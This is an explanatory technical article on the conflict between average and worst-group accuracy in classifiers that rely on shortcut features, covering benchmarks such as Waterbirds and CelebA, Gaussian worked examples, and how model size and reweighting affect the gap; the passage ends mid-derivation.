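# Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy in robust and shortcut classifiers

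## Groups, shortcuts and the two accuracies

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird pictures that machine-learning researchers use to study image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes. Its two classes are waterbird and landbird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the dataset by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests) from another. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

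They then trained a neural network on these images in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The network had probably come to rely partly on the background, a shortcut that gives the right answer for 95% of the training images. Networks trained to avoid the shortcut often do far better on the worst combination and somewhat worse on average, so the network with the higher average accuracy can have the lower worst-group accuracy. We need some definitions to work out how much of this conflict is unavoidable and how much comes from the way people train networks.

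### Groups and features

Each example has an input x (the picture), a label y (waterbird or landbird) and a shortcut attribute a (water or land background). A group, g = (y, a), is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute value, and Waterbirds has four groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on training without group annotations, follows the usual naming and calls the two groups where background and label agree (landbirds on land and waterbirds on water) the majority groups, and the other two the minority groups. The agreement rate, ρ, is the share of examples in which background and label agree. The group mix is the proportion of examples in each group.

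A core feature, such as the shape of the bird, keeps its relation to the label in every group. A shortcut feature, which many papers call a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models this distinction by treating every input as the product of a core part, which stays tied to the label, and a list of attributes whose distribution may shift.

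Definitions of a spurious attribute vary, and one common wording is misleading. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define it as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this would exclude the background in Waterbirds, which predicts the label very well. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), another survey, argues that whether a correlation is spurious should depend on the purpose of the task and not on the correlation's strength, since even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The images alone do not determine which cue is core, because someone who wanted to sort the same pictures by habitat would want the classifier to use the background, and the bird would then be the misleading cue.

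Standard training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the parameters θ of a network f that minimize the average loss ℓ, a penalty for wrong or hesitant predictions, over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

The second expression is the same sum sorted by group, with n_g the size of group g and L_g its average loss. The 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. (Group DRO, the best-known alternative, minimizes the largest L_g instead.)

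A shortcut classifier is one whose predictions depend substantially on a shortcut feature. A robust classifier is one trained or adjusted to depend little on that feature; resistance to deliberately perturbed inputs is a separate subject. Real networks fall somewhere between the two. A network that used only the background would misclassify every waterbird on land. The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy was right on at least that share of every group, so it must have used the birds as well. Sagawa and colleagues stopped training another ERM network after a single pass through the data. It had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy, which is close to pure reliance on the background.

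One popular repair for networks that rely on shortcuts retrains only the last layer, on data with equal numbers from each group. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) explain the hypothesis behind it, which is that an ERM network learns core features but gives the shortcut features too much weight in its final layer. The repair works well, which supports the hypothesis, but LaBonte and colleagues also found that a good part of the gain came from balancing the classes alone, and they call for further study.

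### One classifier, several accuracies

All the accuracies at issue derive from the accuracy within each group. For a classifier f and a test set with m_g examples in group g,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)=\frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

which is just the share of that group that f classifies correctly. With G the set of groups, and q a group mix whose proportions q_g add up to one, the three summary measures are

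$$\mathrm{Average}_q(f)=\sum_{g}q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

$$\mathrm{Worst}(f)=\min_{g}\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

$$\mathrm{Unbiased}(f)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

Average accuracy depends on the mix q of groups, so a reported average means little unless the reader knows which mix was used. Unbiased accuracy is the special case in which every group has the same weight. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the mix. Because a weighted mean cannot be lower than its smallest term, worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy for every mix of the same groups. Average accuracy equals this bound when all the test data come from the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues apply the same argument to losses to show that minimizing the highest average loss over all mixes is equivalent to minimizing the loss on the worst group.

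*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) reports all three measures for ERM on Waterbirds, with 97.2% average, 89.4% unbiased and 76.3% worst-group accuracy. The average is almost the same as the 97.3% reported in 2019 for the same kind of network, but the worst-group accuracy is 16 points higher. Sampling error is about two points on the smallest test groups, so it cannot explain this difference, but differences in training probably do. They barely change the average because a group with 1.2% of the weight can lose 40 points of accuracy and lower the average by less than half a point.

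These Waterbirds averages use different group proportions from those of the test set. Sagawa and colleagues spread each class evenly over the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets so that accuracy on the rare groups could be measured more precisely. With the training proportions, a test set of 5,794 images would contain about 68 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy near 60% on that group would have a standard error of six points. The actual test set has 642 waterbirds on land.

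The price is that the agreement rate drops from 95% in training to 50% in testing, so a plain average over the test images would describe a different population from the one in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measure accuracy in each group of the test set and weight the results by the group's share of the training set. This is adjusted average accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Adjusted}(f)=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

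Adjusted average accuracy estimates how the classifier would do on new images with the same mix of groups as the training set. Both the 97.3% and Seo and Han's 97.2% are adjusted averages. A classifier that identified the background perfectly and ignored the bird would score 95% after adjustment and 50% on the raw test set. The raw average also differs from accuracy on group-balanced data, because 78% of the test birds are landbirds. Seo and Han call accuracy on group-balanced data "unbiased accuracy", while Yang and colleagues call it "adjusted accuracy".

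### The standard datasets

Waterbirds is small and artificial, and some of its labels are wrong, as LaBonte and colleagues note. Three larger datasets usually accompany it.

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut attribute is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, so the problem also occurs in images without pasted backgrounds.

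MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because crowdworkers often used one when writing a contradiction. ERM had an average accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%.

In CivilComments the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity such as a religion or a gender. One of the dataset's two versions merges all the identities into a single attribute, which gives four groups. The other keeps eight identities separate, which gives 16 groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that these 16 groups overlap, because a comment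 can mention several identities. Their shares therefore don't add up to one, and average accuracy is not the weighted mean of the group accuracies. LaBonte and colleagues decline to compare results across the two versions.

The table lists the groups in all four datasets, using the four-group version of CivilComments. The counts come from LaBonte and colleagues, except those for the Waterbirds test set, which come from *Mind the GAP* (2024) because its figures add up to the right total.

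| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| | Landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| | Waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| | Waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 11.1% |
| CelebA | Not blond, woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 48.9% |
| | Not blond, man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| | Blond, woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 12.4% |
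| | Blond, man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 28.0% |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| | Neither, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| | Neither, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| CivilComments | Not toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 55.9% |
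| | Not toxic, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 32.7% |
| | Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| | Toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The adjustment is customary only for Waterbirds because no other dataset in the table has a test mix far from its training mix. Waterbirds is also the only one with two large groups in which the label and the shortcut agree and two small groups in which they disagree. In CelebA, 98% of men are not blond, so being a man predicts non-blond hair, but being a woman does not predict blond hair, since only 24% of women are blond. The group at risk is therefore blond men.

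The link is weaker still in CivilComments, where 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. Yang and colleagues classify datasets by type of imbalance, and they list a spurious correlation for Waterbirds and CelebA but not for CivilComments or MultiNLI. The omission is debatable for MultiNLI, because 76% of the training pairs that contain a negation word are contradictions, though only 7% of all training pairs contain one. It seems right for CivilComments, where low worst-group accuracy may be due as much to the rarity of toxic comments as to any shortcut.

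### New proportions and new inputs

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution otherwise. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describes data as a mixture of domains, each with its own fixed distribution. Test data can then be out-of-distribution in two different ways. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data, but in different proportions. In domain generalization, the test domains are new, as when a tumour detector is tested on tissue slides from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

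A change of group mix is the first of these. Waterbirds on land become more common, but each still looks like the waterbirds on land in the training set. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, use a stripped-down simulation of it, with one core coordinate, one shortcut coordinate and a large number of noise coordinates. The agreement rate falls from 90% in training to 50% in testing, and the distribution of inputs within each group stays exactly as it was. (They write κ for the agreement rate and keep ρ for 2κ − 1.)

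A waterbird in a car park would be a new kind of input. Yang and colleagues use the term attribute generalization for cases like this, where an attribute takes a value that never occurs in training. Accuracy on the existing groups gives no lower bound on accuracy for such inputs. The conflict between average and worst-group accuracy mostly concerns changes in the proportions of a fixed set of groups, where the open question is how much weight each group should get.

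The boundary is not sharp. One of Koh and colleagues' datasets combines both kinds of change, because it has satellite images from regions seen in training but from later years. They also point out that a test domain may appear in the training data, but very rarely. Waterbirds on land, with 56 training images, are close to this case.

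## Why the most accurate classifier can fail a subgroup

Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the data, so a small group has little effect on it. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a fall in its accuracy from 100% to zero lowers the average by only one percentage point. A CelebA classifier that got every blond man wrong and everyone else right would have an average accuracy of 99.1%.

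Each group's share of the data also determines how large a gain on one group is needed to offset a loss on another. If the minority groups make up 5% of the data, as in Waterbirds, one extra point of accuracy on the majority raises the average by 0.95 points, and accuracy on the minority would have to fall by 19 points to cancel that gain. Someone who cares only about the average should therefore accept any smaller loss on the minority.

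Worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy that any mix of groups can produce. When the majority groups all have one accuracy and the minority groups all have another, average accuracy depends only on the agreement rate and forms a straight line when plotted against it. The lines of two different classifiers cross at most once.

Failing a small group would hardly lower average accuracy, but this doesn't show that it would raise it. Average and worst-group accuracy conflict only if raising accuracy on the majority lowers it on the minority.

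### A worked example

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies a model in which the core feature and the shortcut feature are each a single number. A simplified version is easy to solve by hand.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature x has a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ. The shortcut a is also +1 or −1, equals y with probability ρ, and is independent of x given y. Sagawa and colleagues also allow for noise in the shortcut, but here the classifier receives the exact value of a. In Waterbirds terms, y = +1 is a waterbird, a = +1 is a water background, and x is how much the bird looks like a waterbird. A larger σ makes x a less reliable indicator of the label.

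The rule with the best average accuracy picks whichever label is more probable given x and a. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid x,a)}{P(y=-1\mid x,a)}=\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}+a\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=\frac{2x}{\sigma^2}+a\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The first term comes from the core feature and the second from the shortcut. They add because x and a are independent given the label. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a paper on using shortcut features safely, proves the same for any two features that are independent given the label, with a correction when one label is more common than the other.

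The rule predicts +1 when the log-odds are positive. Multiplying by σ²/2 puts it in a simpler form:

$$\text{predict the sign of } x+a\,t,\qquad t=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

So t is the weight on the shortcut, in units of x. The prediction is right when y(x + at) is positive. The product yx has mean 1 and standard deviation σ whichever label is true, while ya is +1 in the majority groups and −1 in the minority groups. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the accuracies are

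$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{majority}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+t}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{minority}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-t}{\sigma}\right)$$

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.95, t rounds to 1.47, the value used for the figures below. The rule correctly classifies 99.3% of the majority and 31.9% of the minority, for an average accuracy of 96.0%. A rule that ignores the shortcut, with t = 0, gets 84.1% in every group and therefore on any mix of groups. The first rule has the highest average accuracy any classifier can reach when the agreement rate is 95%, yet its accuracy on the minority is below the 50% expected from guessing.

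The rule misclassifies a typical waterbird on a land background because most images with the same readings show landbirds. This bird has x = 1, so its appearance favours "waterbird" by odds of about 7.4 to 1, but the background favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. The combined odds are about 2.6 to 1 for "landbird", so 72% of images with these two readings show landbirds, and "landbird" is the more accurate answer for them. Once t is above 1, the shortcut outweighs a typical reading of the core feature, and minority accuracy drops below 50%. At σ = 1, this happens when the agreement rate passes 88%.

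Suppose the agreement rate at test time is r, while the shortcut rule keeps the weight t = 1.47 that suited the training data. Its accuracy is then 0.993r + 0.319(1 − r), which equals the core-only rule's 84.1% when r is about 0.775. Below that rate, the core-only rule is more accurate. If the minority grows from 5% of the data to 20%, the shortcut rule is still more accurate, at 85.8%. At an agreement rate of 50%, the rate in the Waterbirds test set, its accuracy is 65.6%.

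### The curve between the two rules

Weights between 1.47 and 0 are also possible, and varying t traces a tradeoff curve. The table gives some points on this curve for σ = 1, with averages that assume an agreement rate of 95%. The fifth column shows how many points of average accuracy are lost per point of worst-group accuracy gained, for a small further gain.

| Weight t | Majority accuracy | Minority (worst-group) accuracy | Average accuracy | Cost of the next worst-group point | Agreement rate at which this t is best |
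|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.47 | 99.3% | 31.9% | 96.0% | 0.00 | 95% |
| 1.25 | 98.8% | 40.1% | 95.8% | 0.03 | 92% |
| 1.00 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 0.08 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 96.0% | 59.9% | 94.2% | 0.16 | 82% |
| 0.50 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 92.1% | 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 89.4% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 0.53 | 62% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.90 | 50% |

The rule with the best average accuracy has a worst-group accuracy of 31.9%. Raising that to 50.0% lowers average accuracy by only 0.6 points, while the last 15 points of improvement, from 69.1% to 84.1%, lower it by 8.0 points.

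A small reduction in t changes the prediction only for examples where x + at is close to zero. At t = 1.47, the two labels are equally probable for these examples, so the reduction corrects one minority example for each majority example it causes to be misclassified, and average accuracy stays the same. But the minority group is 19 times smaller, so its accuracy rises by 19 times as many percentage points as the majority's falls.

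Near t = 0 the borderline examples are those with x near zero. The core feature is equally uninformative about them in both kinds of group, so 95% of them belong to the majority. A point gained on the minority now costs a whole point on the majority, and the average falls by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points. Differentiating the two accuracies gives the cost at any t:

$$\frac{\text{average accuracy lost}}{\text{worst-group accuracy gained}}=\rho\,e^{-2t/\sigma^2}-(1-\rho)$$

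The rate at which average accuracy falls as worst-group accuracy rises is zero at the average-optimal t and increases steadily to 2ρ − 1 at t = 0. Neither of these two values depends on σ.

Research on fairness has found curves of the same shape. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) studies the lowest error rate a classifier can have under a limit on how differently it treats two demographic groups. For the disparity measures it covers, the tradeoff function is convex, so each further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy more than the one before. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) point out in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that tracing such a frontier exactly requires full knowledge of the data distribution. The Gaussian example meets that requirement by construction, but anyone working with real data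 has to estimate the curve from a finite sample.

No classifier does better than this curve. Suppose one had at least the worst-group accuracy of the t = 0.5 rule and a higher average accuracy at 95% agreement. Its minority accuracy would then be at least as high as the rule's. Since average accuracy is linear in the agreement rate, the new classifier would have a higher average at every rate between zero and 95%, including 73%. But the t = 0.5 rule has the highest possible average at 73%, so no such classifier exists. The same argument works for every t in the table.

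Intermediate rules can also be more accurate than both the shortcut rule and the core-only rule when the test mix is between the extremes. At the crossover rate of 0.775, where those two rules both score 84.1%, the t = 0.5 rule scores 87.9%. Choosing t without knowing the test mix is a separate problem.

### The best rule for the worst group

In this example, the rule with the best worst-group accuracy ignores the shortcut. Changing t to −t swaps the accuracies of the majority and the minority, so t and −t give the same worst-group accuracy, Φ((1 − |t|)/σ), which is highest at t = 0. A negative t, which treats the shortcut as evidence for the opposite label, makes the majority the worst group.

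*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a similar result for a Gaussian model, under the extreme assumption that the training data contain no minority examples. Worst-group error falls as the classifier aligns more strongly with the core direction and rises as it aligns more strongly with the shortcut direction. The unseen groups have the highest error if the classifier follows the shortcut, and the seen groups do if it uses the shortcut in reverse.

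Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, warn that symmetry alone is not a proof, because a symmetric function can have its best values off the axis, one on each side. The formula above rules this out when the classifier sees the shortcut exactly. Garg and colleagues prove it for linear classifiers when the shortcut is noisy too. In their model both features have variance 1, the core feature has mean ±μ_c and the shortcut has mean ±μ_s. If the classifier puts weight v on the core feature and u on the shortcut, its worst-group accuracy is

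$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{v\,\mu_c-|u|\,\mu_s}{\sqrt{v^2+u^2}}\right)\le\Phi(\mu_c)$$

Any weight on the shortcut, positive or negative, lowers the numerator and raises the denominator. The two sides are equal only if u is zero and v is positive.

When all four groups are equally common, the shortcut agrees with the label half the time and carries no information about it. The core-only rule therefore has the highest possible average accuracy on this mix, which is 84.1% when σ = 1. A classifier's worst-group accuracy cannot exceed its average, so no classifier that uses only x and a, linear or not, can have a worst-group accuracy above 84.1% when σ = 1.

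This bound conflicts with a claim that Garg and colleagues make for their own method, which trains separate parts of a network on easy and hard examples. With μ_s = 2 and μ_c = 1, they calculate that one linear classifier has a worst-group error of at least 15.9%. Two specialists, one for the majority and one for the minority, would each have an error of 1.3%, so they conclude that separate parts remove the 14.6-point gap. But the specialists reach 1.3% only if it is known whether each example comes from a majority or minority group. A network that has to infer this from the same two features is still a function of those features, so the equal-mix argument limits it to 84.1% accuracy like any other. The calculation therefore doesn't show that separate parts help real networks, though they may well do so.

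The equal mix also links the worst-group problem to ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues show that, given unlimited data, logistic regression with all groups weighted equally puts zero weight on the shortcut and 2/σ² on the core feature, which is the log-odds above without the second term. In a 2019 paper, they had already proved more generally that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters and some technical conditions hold, the model with the best worst-group loss also has the best average loss for some mix. The same paper gives a counterexample for non-convex losses, with two data points and one parameter, in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6 but every weighting of the points leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so there may be no weighting that makes average training find the model with the best worst-group loss.

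Ignoring the shortcut is best only because the groups are equally hard. Suppose the core feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the majority and 1.5 in the minority, perhaps because birds are harder to make out against an unusual background. With t = 0, minority accuracy is 74.8%. With t = −0.2, which leans slightly against the shortcut, majority and minority accuracy are both 78.8%. The rule of this form with the highest worst-group accuracy therefore still uses the background, but in the opposite direction from the training correlation.

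### When the conflict shrinks

The size of the conflict between average and worst-group accuracy depends on how uncertain the label remains given the core feature, and how much the shortcut reduces that uncertainty. The next table shows results for different values of σ and ρ. Each average assumes the agreement rate in its row.

| σ | ρ | Average-optimal rule: average | Average-optimal rule: worst group | Core-only rule: every group |
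|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 99.2% | 89.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 96.0% | 31.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 95.0% | 0.7% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 87.3% | 67.4% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99.0% | 9.7% | 84.1% |

With a clearer core feature (σ = 0.5), switching from the average-optimal rule to the core-only rule lowers average accuracy by 1.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 8.0 points. As σ approaches zero, both rules approach 100% accuracy in every group. With a very noisy core feature (σ = 2), the average-optimal rule is almost the same as using the shortcut alone, which would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group.

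A weaker correlation also reduces the conflict, and at ρ = 0.5 the two rules are identical. A stronger correlation increases it. The theorem in the 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues uses an agreement rate of 2,000 in 2,001. At σ = 1, the most accurate rule for that mix classifies 99.95% of all examples correctly, but only 0.3% of the minority.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on predicting algorithm performance, gives a general condition for shortcut features. During training, the shortcut carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and during deployment it carries none. The deployment requirement is stricter than necessary, because a conflict can arise even when the shortcut is still informative. In the Gaussian example, the shortcut still carries information at an agreement rate of 70%, but a rule tuned to 95% relies on it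 so heavily that ignoring it would be better.

Extra information about the label raises accuracy only if it changes some decisions, so it is not enough on its own to create a conflict between average and worst-group accuracy. A synthetic dataset in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* has two binary features, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. The shortcut matches it 95% of the time in one part of the training data and 70% in the other, or 82.5% overall if the parts are equally large. When the two features disagree, the shortcut is more likely to be right, so the best rule for the training data always follows the shortcut, and the core feature never changes a decision.

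At test time the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time. An ERM network scored 9.9%, while a network trained to use only the core feature scored 74.9%. A rule that predicted the opposite of the shortcut would score 90%. If the core feature had matched the label 85% of the time, the most accurate rule on the training data would have ignored the shortcut, although the shortcut would still have carried information about the label. In the Gaussian example, some values of x near zero always leave the label in doubt, so any correlation between the shortcut and the label changes some decisions.

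Some benchmarks add this uncertainty deliberately. In ColorMNIST, the task is to separate coloured images of the handwritten digits 0–4 from those of 5–9. Its makers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label at most 75% of the time, and they made colour a better predictor than shape in training. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports that an ERM network scored 27.9% on test images where the colour correlation had changed, while a network trained on greyscale images scored 72.1%. A classifier that has to use colour in the same way on every mix of groups can't avoid the conflict between average and worst-group accuracy here, because the flipped labels can't be predicted from shape.

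Waterbirds should be different because the bird's body determines the label, as hair colour does in CelebA (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023). When a core feature determines the label, the best possible classifier for the training data is also the best for any other mix of groups, so there is no trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. Networks trained with ERM still use the shortcut, even when it predicts the label less accurately than the core feature.

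*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies the same problem in an artificial setting. Two input coordinates together determine the label, and a third is a shortcut that fails on a small minority of examples. A classifier that used only the first two would be perfect, but according to the paper, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, prioritizes the shortcut.

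The two accuracies alone are not enough to tell which kind of conflict a dataset has. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.95 and σ = 0.743, the average-optimal rule has an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, the same figures as the 2019 ERM network on Waterbirds. This match is weak evidence that the two problems are alike, because any classifier with about 99% on the majority and 60% on the minority will average about 97%. If the birds were as hard to tell apart as the classes in the Gaussian example, no classifier could get above 91.1% on the worst group, and reaching that figure would lower average accuracy by about six points.

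The labels in Waterbirds come from the species of the bird, so a classifier that recognized the species would not have to give up average accuracy to improve worst-group accuracy, except where labels are wrong or birds are hard to see. Most of the conflict between the two on Waterbirds therefore probably comes from training large networks on a finite number of images, not from a lack of information in the images.

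## How training and model size widen the gap

In the Gaussian example, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy comes from the data distribution, so more training examples would not close it. Training on a finite sample can widen the gap. Many classifiers can fit the sample perfectly, and if training tends to produce one that relies on the shortcut, worst-group accuracy ends up lower than it has to be.

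### Memorizing the exceptions

A large network can reach zero training error on Waterbirds either by learning to recognize birds or by learning to recognize backgrounds and memorizing the 240 training images in which the background misleads. Memorizing an image means fitting it through details that occur in no other image, which doesn't help with new ones. A network that relies on backgrounds and memorization therefore misclassifies most new waterbirds on land. A small network can't memorize much, so if the training loss gives those 240 images enough weight, the network can reduce the loss only by learning a pattern that covers them.

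In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes with the minority groups upweighted. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so all four groups had equal weight and one waterbird on land counted as much as 62 landbirds on land.

In one experiment on CelebA, ten-layer image networks were trained at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. As width increased, training error fell to zero and average test error decreased, but worst-group test error rose to over 60%.

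For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used simpler models. They passed each picture through a fixed, pretrained network, multiplied the features by a random matrix, and fitted logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 of these random projections. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 projections that still misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. No model with zero training error had a worst-group test error below 42.4%.

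They also repeated the experiments with ERM. Worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, while the best average errors (4.6% and 4.2%) came from very large models. Increasing model size therefore cancelled the benefit of upweighting but had little effect on worst-group accuracy under ERM, which was already low. Later papers sometimes miss this distinction. For example, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, describe the 2020 result as one about ERM.

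### Majority share and noise

To find out which properties of the data matter, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each example had 100 core coordinates with mean y and variance 100, and 100 shortcut coordinates with mean a and variance 1. They again fitted upweighted logistic regression to random projections.

Averaging the core coordinates gives one reading with a standard deviation of 1, as in the Gaussian example, so no classifier can have a worst-group error below 15.9%. The best small model had an error of 28.5%, and the large models levelled off at around 55%. About 16 points of the large models' error are therefore unavoidable with this data, and the other 39 come from how the models learned.

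When the shortcut was removed by setting its mean to zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Large models also beat every small one when the majority and minority groups were equally common. Small models did better only if the core coordinates were at least as noisy as the shortcut coordinates. Average error fell as models grew in all of these settings.

The number of examples a model has to memorize helps explain this. A model that follows the shortcut has to memorize the 300 minority examples. A model that follows the core feature misclassifies about 16% of all 3,000 examples and has to memorize those, roughly 480. If training favours solutions that need less memorization, it will favour the shortcut here, but not when the minority is large or the shortcut is noisy.

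Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with one core coordinate, one shortcut coordinate and N coordinates of pure noise. When N is large enough for the model to fit every example, logistic regression with a vanishing penalty on the weights w points in the same direction as the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

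The max-margin classifier has the smallest squared norm, ‖w‖², of all classifiers that separate the training data with a margin of at least 1. With many noise coordinates, each example has a noise pattern almost unrelated to any other, so the model can fit one example through its own pattern with hardly any effect on the rest. Each example memorized adds to ‖w‖². The squared norm needed grows with the number of minority examples if a classifier uses only the shortcut, and with the whole training set if it uses only the core feature. With an extreme majority share and a noisy core feature, the max-margin classifier provably gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. Without the noise coordinates, and with unlimited data, upweighted logistic regression gets less than a quarter of that group wrong.

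### Deleting data instead of reweighting it

The constraints in the formula contain no group weights, so in this linear setting, upweighting the minority doesn't change the solution once the model can fit every example. Deleting majority examples does change it, because removing their constraints lowers the penalty for relying on the core feature.

Sagawa and colleagues deleted examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest one. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 224 images in Waterbirds. Larger models then did better both on average and on the worst group. The table shows their CelebA results.

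| Training on CelebA | Network | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | Widest | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Minority upweighted | Narrowest | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Minority upweighted | Wide, zero training error | below 11.3% | over 60% |
| Majority subsampled | Wide | 11.1% | 15.1% |

A strong penalty on large weights also lowered the worst-group error of the large upweighted models, because it kept them from reaching zero training error, but it raised their average error. The penalty did not help models trained with ERM.

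LaBonte and colleagues found a similar contrast when they balanced classes instead of groups and fine-tuned pretrained networks to nearly zero loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, showing the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight, made worst-group accuracy collapse as training went on. The researchers believe the networks overfitted the rare group inside the smaller class, whose few examples were repeated many times. Deleting examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA.

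On Waterbirds, deletion by class backfired because cutting landbirds, the larger class, to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. A mixture of partial deletion and resampling did best, with 81.1% worst-group accuracy. Deletion is useful when it spares the rare groups, which is easy to ensure with group labels but otherwise depends on chance.

### Geometric and statistical skew

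The counting argument depends on a noisy core feature, so it doesn't explain why networks use the background when the bird predicts the label perfectly. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) considers only tasks where a simple rule based on the core feature makes no errors and the shortcut is less reliable. It finds two reasons why training still leads to reliance on the shortcut.

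Nagarajan and colleagues call the first one "geometric skew". A larger group usually includes harder examples, so a classifier needs larger weights to fit the majority group than the minority group. They observed that the weights grow with the number of examples on two image datasets, but they assume this growth in their theory and don't explain it.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose the core reading always has the same sign as the label, and the shortcut is +1 or −1. The hardest majority example has a core reading of size 0.5, and the hardest minority example has one of size 1. With weight v on the core feature and u on the shortcut, the max-margin classifier minimizes v² + u² subject to

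$$0.5\,v+u\ge 1,\qquad v-u\ge 1$$

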